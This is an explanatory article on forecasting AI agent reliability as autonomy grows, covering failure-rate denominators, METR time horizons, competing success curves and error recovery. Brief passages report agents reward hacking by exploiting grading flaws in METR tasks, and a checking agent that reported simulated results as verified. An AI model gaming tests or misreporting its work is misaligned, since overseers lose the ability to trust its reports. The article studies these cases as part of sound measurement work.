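# Forecasting AI agent reliability as autonomy increases

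## What a failure rate is and which trend is in question

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, check it against the policy and send the money back. Agents now write and test software, answer customers and gather material for research. Each year's models complete more of the tasks researchers test them on, and people give them longer jobs and check less of the work. It is hard to forecast whether deployed agents will fail more or less often as this continues, partly because "failure rate" has several meanings, and the rate can fall in one sense while rising in another.

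### The terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, while acknowledging that there is no agreed definition. The tools matter for failure because they let a model take wrong actions, such as deleting a file, as well as give wrong answers.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person's approval. It grows when tasks get longer, when permissions widen (from reading files to deleting them, for example) and when people review less. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use the word more narrowly, for the extent to which a developer designs an agent to run without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the choice of tools as part of a separate concept, agency, so a program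 that can only call a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. The broader sense is more useful for forecasting failures, because permissions limit the damage an unwatched mistake can do. Neither sense has a standard scale, a gap that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note across the field in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) report accuracy, the average share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Engineers count high success rates in nines. Two nines is 99%, or one failure in 100, and three nines is 99.9%, or one in 1,000. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten.

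A time horizon describes an agent's reliability in terms of task difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR reads the figure off a curve fitted to success at different task lengths. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore fail at about half of the test tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is and that the agent usually finishes much faster than the human, although many readers take the name to mean that the agent works alone for that long.

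### Failures per what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity over which they were counted. The engineering handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines it as failures per unit time, but allows the unit to be hours, cycles or operations. For AI systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running one command). They insist that a count of failures without such a denominator is not a rate. For example, a news story about an agent that wiped a database shows that this can happen, but not whether it happens once in a thousand sessions or once in a hundred million.

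The choice of denominator can also reverse the direction of a trend. Take an invented agent whose operator upgrades the model and then gives it longer jobs. Assume that a single wrong step spoils a task and that steps fail independently, so that a task of *n* steps, each with error chance *q*, fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. (Real agents sometimes notice a slip and repair it, so this is only arithmetic.)

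| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 400 |
| Steps per task | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of error per step | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Chance that a task fails | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Failed tasks per day | about 20 | about 20 |

The agent's error rate per step has halved, but it fails about two and a half times as often per task, and the number of failed tasks per day is unchanged at about 20. The agent now takes 40,000 steps a day instead of 20,000 with no more failed tasks, although each failed task spoils 100 steps of work instead of 20. Which figure is most useful depends on who is using it. A customer who hands over a single job needs the rate per task, while the team that cleans up afterwards cares about the number of failures per day.

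The failure rate also depends on what counts as a task. If the operator splits each 100-step job into five pieces and counts each piece as a task, the failure rate per task drops from 4.9% to 1.0%, even though the agent is no better. METR guards against this by requiring a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when sampling agent activity. It drew one of its samples call by call because it could not reliably link the calls into sessions, and it warns that this gives more weight to workflows with many calls.

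Insurers have long used imperfect denominators. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, stresses that the unit an insurer counts is only a proxy for true exposure, which nobody can know because it depends on too many things and keeps changing. Car insurers count car-months, although a car has almost no risk of a collision in a locked garage and a high risk on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Tool calls are a similar proxy, since listing a folder's contents and wiring money each count as one call despite their different risks.

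Two people can read the same log, use the same denominator and still report different failure rates, because they count different things as failures. Pan and colleagues count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the final answer is right, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. A benchmark that grades only final answers would pass the first case and fail the second.

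### From errors to harm

Most people who ask about failure rates want to know how much will go wrong in a month or a year, and for that the error rate is one factor among four:

**harm per period = number of tasks × chance of error per task × chance the error is not caught × severity**

In symbols, *H* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *s*, where *c* is the share of errors that a person or an automatic check stops in time. An error that gets past both and takes effect is an uncaught failure. Severity, *s*, is how much harm a failure does. Actuaries compute it as the average loss per claim. For example, Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, divide $18,750,000 of losses by 7,500 claims to get a severity of $2,500.

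The identity slightly extends one that insurers use. Bouska writes expected losses as exposure units times frequency times severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores an agent's safety from the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Insurers don't need a separate term for the catch rate, because a mistake that someone stops in time seldom becomes a claim. For agents, the catch rate should be separate because people review less of their work as autonomy increases.

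Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain an error. If checks catch 90% of these, 100 failures a day go uncaught. At an average cost of $50 each, they cause $5,000 of harm a day.

Because the factors multiply, a change in one can cancel out an improvement in another. If the company adopts a model that cuts the share of tasks containing an error from 1% to 0.1%, and stops reviewing the work as a result, it still has 100 uncaught failures a day. The same happens if it keeps the review but runs ten times as many tasks. A seemingly small fall in the catch rate, from 90% to 80%, doubles the number of errors that get through, just as doubling the error rate would.

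The identity is exact only if each factor is measured on the cases that remain after the previous one. Severity must therefore be averaged over uncaught failures. If reviewers mostly catch the obvious and harmless failures, the ones they miss will be worse than average, and a severity figure based on all failures will be too low.

Averages also hide the task mix, which is the distribution of tasks and conditions that an agent meets in use (reliability engineers call it the operational profile). Suppose 90,000 of the company's daily tasks are routine and 10,000 are hard, with 500 errors in each group. Checks catch 96% of the routine errors and 84% of the hard ones, leaving 20 routine and 80 hard errors uncaught, or 100 in total. If hard tasks grow to 20,000 a day while the total stays at 100,000, uncaught failures rise to about 178, even though the agent and the reviewers perform as well as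 before on each kind of task. When the mix changes, a forecaster therefore has to multiply the number of tasks, the error rate and the share of errors missed for each kind of task, then add the results.

Averages describe severity worse than they describe any other factor. If a company's agents fail 100 times a day at a mean cost of $50, every failure might cost $50, or a year's failures might all be harmless except one that costs $1.8 million. In the second case, the company could watch its agents for six months and see nothing alarming. Pan and colleagues consider such heavy-tailed severity common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the rare disaster.

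### Three different forecasts

"Will agents become more reliable?" can ask for any of three forecasts, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One trend is the change in error rate as newer models do the same tasks under the same supervision. The number of tasks and the review routine stay fixed, and benchmark scores are the natural evidence. Extrapolating to models that nobody has trained yet assumes that the test tasks resemble the real work, and that whatever has reduced the error rate so far will keep reducing it below the levels anyone has measured. It also assumes a steady catch rate, but the same reviewers following the same routine may catch a smaller share of errors once a model stops making glaring mistakes, because subtle ones make up more of what remains. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability applies to one exact configuration and may lapse when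 the model, the prompt or the tools change. Extrapolation therefore also depends on successive models being similar enough for the trend to continue.

A second forecast concerns the same model under less supervision. Feng and colleagues give the example of a single agent with a fixed set of tools and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At their lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the research, while the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. The model's ability is the same at every level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this distinction to organisations, where an assessment of what an agent can do informs the decision about how much autonomy to allow it but does not settle it.

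Yet three of the four factors can change. The error rate may rise because tasks are longer and nobody corrects the agent partway through, the catch rate may fall, and failures may become more severe as the agent gets more permissions. Year-to-year improvement in models has little bearing on these changes. The forecast extrapolates across levels of autonomy rather than over time, and it assumes that an agent's behavior under close supervision predicts its behavior under loose supervision. Records from supervised use are an awkward basis for this because they show what the agent and the user achieved together, so if the user refused a destructive command, the log contains no failure.

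The third forecast is about what happens in practice, where models improve and autonomy grows at the same time. Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents in use as jointly determined by the model, the user and the product's design, so a deployed agent's record reflects human decisions as well as the model's skill. The volume of work and the mix of tasks change too. Anyone who extends such a record into the future assumes that models will keep improving and that people will keep granting autonomy in the same proportion to that improvement. If managers relaxed review only until failures became a nuisance, their failure rate might stay flat for years while the models got much better. The flat rate would reflect the managers' tolerance for failure, and it would be a poor guide to what would happen if a competitor persuaded them to relax review faster.

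If the company with 100 uncaught failures a day adopts a new model that halves the error rate, and nothing else changes, the number falls to 50. If it keeps the old model but lightens review, so that 70% of errors are caught instead of 90%, the number rises to 300. With both the new model and lighter review, the number is 150, or 300 if the company also doubles the number of tasks. So the claim that agents are becoming more reliable can be true of the model even as the company's customers encounter three times as many failures.

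### Who needs the answer

A company that deploys agents has to decide which checks to drop before it has any record of working without them, so it depends on the second forecast. The accuracy figure in a model's launch announcement does not provide that forecast. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

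Insurers need the third forecast, and they have to stake money on it. Werner and Modlin base ratemaking on an equation in which premiums for a future period cover that period's expected losses and expenses and leave the target profit. Insurers can use past claims to estimate those losses as long as the exposure unit keeps the same relationship to losses. Bouska warned that severe discontinuities can disrupt this relationship beyond repair. A policy priced by the number of agents a client runs would have this problem if the client went from approving every action to approving none, because the agent count and the premium would stay the same while the risk changed.

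For regulators, choosing the denominator of a failure rate is a policy decision. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration works with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target requires an agreed definition of a catastrophic error and a reliable count of hours flown. Agents have no equivalent of the flight hour yet. A legal limit on failures per task would reward developers for splitting jobs into smaller tasks, and a limit on failures per tool call would let an agent lower its measured failure rate by adding harmless calls.

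## How success falls as tasks get longer

The time a skilled person would need for a task is the closest equivalent agents have to a flight hour. METR has timed people on many of its test tasks, so it can compare agents' success on short and long ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the best agents in METR's 2025 paper almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

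A forecaster needs a curve that joins those two ends. METR focuses on the 50% point because it is the easiest to estimate, but most companies want an agent that succeeds far more often, so they have to use the curve to find the task length at which an agent is reliable enough. Analysts have proposed four curves, which differ little around the 50% point but a great deal on short tasks. The curves also suggest different reasons why agents fail.

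### Four curves

METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

The odds of success are therefore (*h*/*t*)ᵝ, and the slope β sets how fast they fall. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a third of two-hour tasks if the slope is 1, and 40% of them if it is 0.6. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each agent and calculates the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)¹ᐟᵝ. The curve uses task length as a measure of difficulty and does not model what goes wrong during a task.

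A simpler curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human work, which gives

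*p* = 2⁻ᵗᐟʰ

Doubling the length of a task then squares the success probability. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, because the success probability halves each time the task grows by that length.

A constant hazard would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks, the agent had to get every one right, and it could not repair a mistake. The predicted success rate for an hour-long task is the same whether it is divided into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces. Under a constant hazard, high success rates require much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693.

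Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best performer, METR's 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, which was within the margin of error. The human results fitted worse. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would complete about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might combine people of different ability.

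In January 2026 Gus Hamilton allowed the hazard to change over the course of a task. He fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* the shape. When *k* is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the hazard rises. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises Hamilton's estimates of *k*, which lay between 0.6 and 0.9 for frontier models and near 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* had no clear link to model size.

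In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord conceded that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, chiefly because these results put *k* significantly below 1 for every model. If *k* is 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time at one task length succeeds 35% of the time when the length doubles, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. Assuming a constant hazard therefore underestimates success on long tasks. It also overestimates success on short ones, because it puts the 99% horizon at 1/69 of the 50% horizon, when a *k* of 0.6 puts it at about 1/1,160.

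Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible independently of the data. In the case he cites, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, and he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

Jacob Hilton arrived at the logistic curve by another route. A longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to include a very hard one, and Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, lets the hardest subtask decide the outcome. Bradley–Terry scores are a standard way to rate players in contests such as chess, where the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. In Hilton's version the contest is between an agent and a task. The agent gets *a* random draws from some range of numbers, the task gets *b*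 draws, and the agent succeeds if it holds the highest number. Every draw is equally likely to be the highest, so

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *b* is proportional to the task's length, this is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1.

METR's curve can have any slope, but Hilton's reasoning implies a slope near 1 for every agent. When he ran METR's code, the slopes for AI models were between 0.71 and 1.13, mostly a little under 1, and the slope for people was 0.56. Errors in the task lengths would flatten the slopes, and METR estimates that one person's time for a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. METR also found in March 2026 that using a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than using a separate slope for each. That fits Hilton's account, although it may only mean that the separate slopes were too noisy to be useful.

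Hilton considers both his own account and Ord's incomplete, because his leaves out the possibility that an agent fails on one of the easier subtasks, and Ord's constant hazard doesn't allow for recovery from small errors. Ord replied that a more natural model would require the agent to pass a series of subtasks of varying difficulty, and that he had always expected a better model to replace his own. If failures come from a chain of small risks, halving the chance of a slip at every step doubles the horizon, but if they come from the hardest subtask, making the routine steps more reliable helps little.

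### The four curves applied to one agent

On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The constant-hazard curve and Hilton's curve each have one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon is enough to determine them. The other two curves can be fitted to pass through both points.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon |
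|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | about 4 minutes | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry (slope 1) | 72 minutes | about 3 minutes | 33% |
| Logistic through both points | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds | 40% |
| Weibull through both points | 27 minutes | about 2.5 seconds | 38% |

The 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 100. All of them are extrapolated, and a job that takes a person 2.5 seconds is hardly a task for an agent. The table shows only that two points in the middle of a curve reveal little about its end. The logistic and Weibull horizons differ by a factor of about 3 here, compared with the factor of 20 that Ord cites, partly because both curves have to pass through the same two points.

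METR reads the 80% horizon of 27 minutes off its fitted logistic, so the logistic in the table is METR's own curve, with a slope of about 0.58. The mismatch with 93 minutes therefore doesn't refute a constant hazard. Ord noticed that this model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one, and he expected Hamilton's fit to give it a more human *k*. (The two points alone imply 0.48.) Instead, the fit to all the tasks gave it a *k* like that of other agents, and Ord said he was "pretty puzzled".

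METR has since shown that a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve, because the logistic predicts near-certain success there. METR altered the record of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. In another variant, METR capped success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks. METR didn't choose that figure with much care, but if agents do have a ceiling like this, they can't complete even the shortest tasks 99.9% of the time, and all four curves are wrong at the short end.

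### Whether the hazard falls within a task

Hamilton's result could mean that an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the job and is less likely to fail in the second. It could also be an effect of averaging. Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of work, and that mixing them would make the hazard appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

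Suppose that in a hypothetical suite, half the tasks of every length have a hazard, or risk of failure per minute, of 2% and the other half have a hazard of 0.2%. A plot of success against length would show a hazard of 1.1% for the shortest tasks, about 0.7% at one hour and about 0.3% at three hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but it appears to fall with length because almost all the long tasks that succeed come from the easier half.

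Zhao proves that this sort of mixture could produce METR's logistic curve whenever the curve's slope is 1 or less. Tasks with a rising hazard could also produce the same curve if their difficulties varied enough. Success rates at different task lengths therefore cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, however many tasks METR adds.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Running a task twice doubles the total hazard the agent faces. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length does the same, so the agent should pass a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it passes a two-hour task once. The single task must be more than twice as long to be equally difficult if the hazard falls during the task, and less than twice as long if it rises. The chance of passing twice at length *t* equals the chance of passing once at length 2¹ᐟᵏ × *t*,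 where *k* is now the shape of the hazard within a task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older set, the results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer set, the results for nine of the ten frontier models also pointed to a rising hazard when Zhao used all eligible tasks, but none did so clearly on the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people instead of estimating it.

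The test depends on strong assumptions: repeated runs are independent, the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If the last assumption is wrong, the same numbers could arise simply because difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and checked the results personally. Zhao considers the question open until someone tests agents on the same task at several lengths.

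Forecasters can still use the falling curves to predict average success on new tasks from the same mix. But if an agent has worked for three hours without trouble, that may mean only that the task was easy, so it is a poor reason to stop checking an agent whose next task may be hard.

### Whether errors cause more errors

Experimenters can avoid the mixing problem by making a task longer without making it harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) devised a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If every step succeeds with the same probability *q* and the model never corrects itself, its chance of failure should reach 50% after ln 0.5 / ln *q* steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and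 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the horizon.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on, so the hazard rose even though the steps were all alike.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues then edited the models' earlier answers. When all of those answers were corrected, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, and found that making the models larger did not eliminate it. They suggest that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will follow mistakes with more mistakes.

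Reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy in Qwen3 models. With "thinking" switched on, they were as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when all were right. Thinking also allowed models to execute far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Long inputs can also lower accuracy without any earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites work in which performance falls as the input gets longer, even if the added text is only blank space.

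The running-sum experiment is simple enough to isolate a cause, but it cannot show how much that cause matters in real work. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for something similar in ordinary tool use by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Successful runs tend to share a core set of tool calls. After a call outside that set, the next one was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the usual rate. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than planted errors are, because an unusual call may not be a mistake and one underlying confusion could produce several in a row. Lee also found that failed and successful runs looked alike for the first half. Restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the midpoint raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

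The latest models still do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for working 3D scenes, groups its scores by the number of stages in a task. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code dropped to roughly a fifth of their short-task scores by 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, so the decline depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. Scenes with more stages are also more complicated, so these scores, unlike the running sums, reflect difficulty as well as length.

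### Whether agents recover

An error ruins a task only if nobody corrects it, and the small models tested seldom correct their own. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with a stronger model as judge. Between 79% and 96% of runs contained at least one error, depending on the benchmark. The model later recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors. Frontier agents may well do better, since Qwen3-8B is much smaller.

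Larger agents also leave many errors uncorrected until it is too late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on programming tasks in a terminal. An AI model drafted the labels and two people checked each run. In half of the runs, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was around step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16, so a supervisor who waited for that sign would usually have stepped in too late.

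In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief that had led to the problem, so it came back. An AI model did all the labelling and no human checked it, so the exact counts are less reliable than those from the terminal tasks.

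These early errors don't establish that the hazard falls during a task. Calculating a hazard rate also requires a count of the steps at which agents could have failed but didn't, and a collection of failed runs leaves out most of those steps. Wang and colleagues' sample also leaves out the runs in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded, so it makes recovery look rarer than it is.

Errors need not accumulate if a system removes each one before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrates this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a single unchecked agent would have to average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. The paper's system gave each move to fresh agents, sampled answers until one was far enough ahead in a vote, and finished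 without an error. None of the four curves would have predicted this from the record of one agent working alone, because the vote changes how errors turn into failures. The method needs a task that splits into small steps, each with an answer that the agents can work out from the current position, and few jobs split as neatly as the Towers of Hanoi.

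## How time horizons have grown, and what they say about high reliability

A success curve describes one agent at one time, so to forecast, METR plots each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. The points rise roughly exponentially, and in recent years the horizon has doubled about every four months. A company that wants to run agents unattended cares more about the 99% horizon. Nobody has measured that, so a forecast of it has to start from the 50% trend and assume how far behind the 99% horizon is.

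### How METR builds the trend

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, contains about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR notes that none takes over 30 hours. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

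Each agent usually attempts each task six or eight times, and a program grades the attempts. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work (reward hacking), so METR flags suspicious runs and several people review them before settling the scores. METR then fits a success curve to each agent's results, finds the 50% horizon on that curve, and fits a regression line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

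METR puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, but recent growth has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). Jonas Moss reanalysed the same data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% success rates as very similar, so about four months is a reasonable current figure for both.

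METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

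The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but an error that doubled every model's horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size would change the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by about five months.

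An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope of the trend line. Such an error could arise if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR also acknowledges that the times for most of its longer tasks are estimates, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### How far 99% lags behind 50%

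Toby Ord calculated that, under his constant-hazard curve, agents should reach 99% success at a given task length about six doublings after they reach 50%, if all horizons double together. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and a 69-fold increase takes 6.1 doublings. Each further nine of reliability, starting with 99.9%, shortens the horizon by another factor of ten and so takes 3.3 more doublings.

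If time horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 43 months after they reach 50%, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 23 months. If horizons double every four months, agents reach 99% about 24 months after 50%, and each further nine takes another 13 months.

These figures rest on the assumption of a constant hazard. The same calculation with the other curves gives the following lags:

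| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Wait for 99%, 7-month doubling | Wait for 99%, 4-month doubling | Each further nine (7-month / 4-month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months | 23 / 13 months |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 6.6 | 46 months | 27 months | 23 / 13 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 10.2 | 71 months | 41 months | 39 / 22 months |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 11.1 | 77 months | 44 months | 39 / 22 months |

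METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026 and, since correcting its curve-fitting that March, has put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. From that starting point, if horizons double every four months, agents would complete 99% of 12-hour tasks by early 2028 under the constant-hazard curve and by mid-2029 under the Weibull curve. If horizons double every seven months, the dates would be late 2029 and early 2032.

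None of these waits applies to the 99.9% horizon if agents fail a small share of even trivial tasks, as in METR's variant that caps the success rate at 99.5%. Longer horizons alone would not raise that cap.

### Whether the horizons double together

The lag rule also holds only if the gap between the horizons stays the same from one model to the next. The only direct evidence for this comes from the 80% horizon, and it is weaker than it looks because METR's curve has just two adjustable numbers for each agent and so cannot fit high and low success rates separately. METR warns that getting better at very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. It says the 80% figure was originally an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

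Taken at face value, METR's figures show a widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was about four times its 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, released that August, as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6's were about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10. In the logistic curve, a ratio of 4 corresponds to a slope of 1 and a ratio of 10 to a slope of about 0.6. If the change is real, agents have moved from the second row of the table to the last, and the wait for 99% reliability has grown by more than four doublings.

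The widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may not be real. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes, the ratio between the two horizons was only a little over 4. METR also fitted other reasonable curves to recent models' results, which lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Those changes would narrow the gap. Noise in the task lengths tends to exaggerate the gap by making the 80% horizon look too short and the best models' 50% horizon look too long. A few failures on very short tasks and some errors in measuring how long people take could therefore account for most of the apparent widening.

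### A typical task or a random one

The meaning of an 80% horizon is also disputed. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Moss built this variation into a model from educational testing, where statisticians estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. In his model, each task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random amount. An 80% horizon can then refer to a task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls typical, or to a task picked at random from all tasks of that length, which he calls marginal.

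A made-up example shows why the two differ. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing the average one-hour task, or odds of 4 to 1. Half of the real one-hour tasks are easier, with odds 20 times better, and half are harder, with odds 20 times worse. The agent passes 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, so it passes only 58% overall. The easy tasks cannot make up for the hard ones because success cannot go above 100%. If the agent's chance on the average task were 50%, it would pass 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, so its overall rate would also be 50%.

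METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated it at 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long for most practical purposes, because a company that hands over a task rarely knows whether it is an easy one.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, replied that METR's figure is closer to the figure for a random task. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones, so the spread of difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Moss conceded that he was wrong to say METR measured typical tasks, but doubted that its method captured random ones either.

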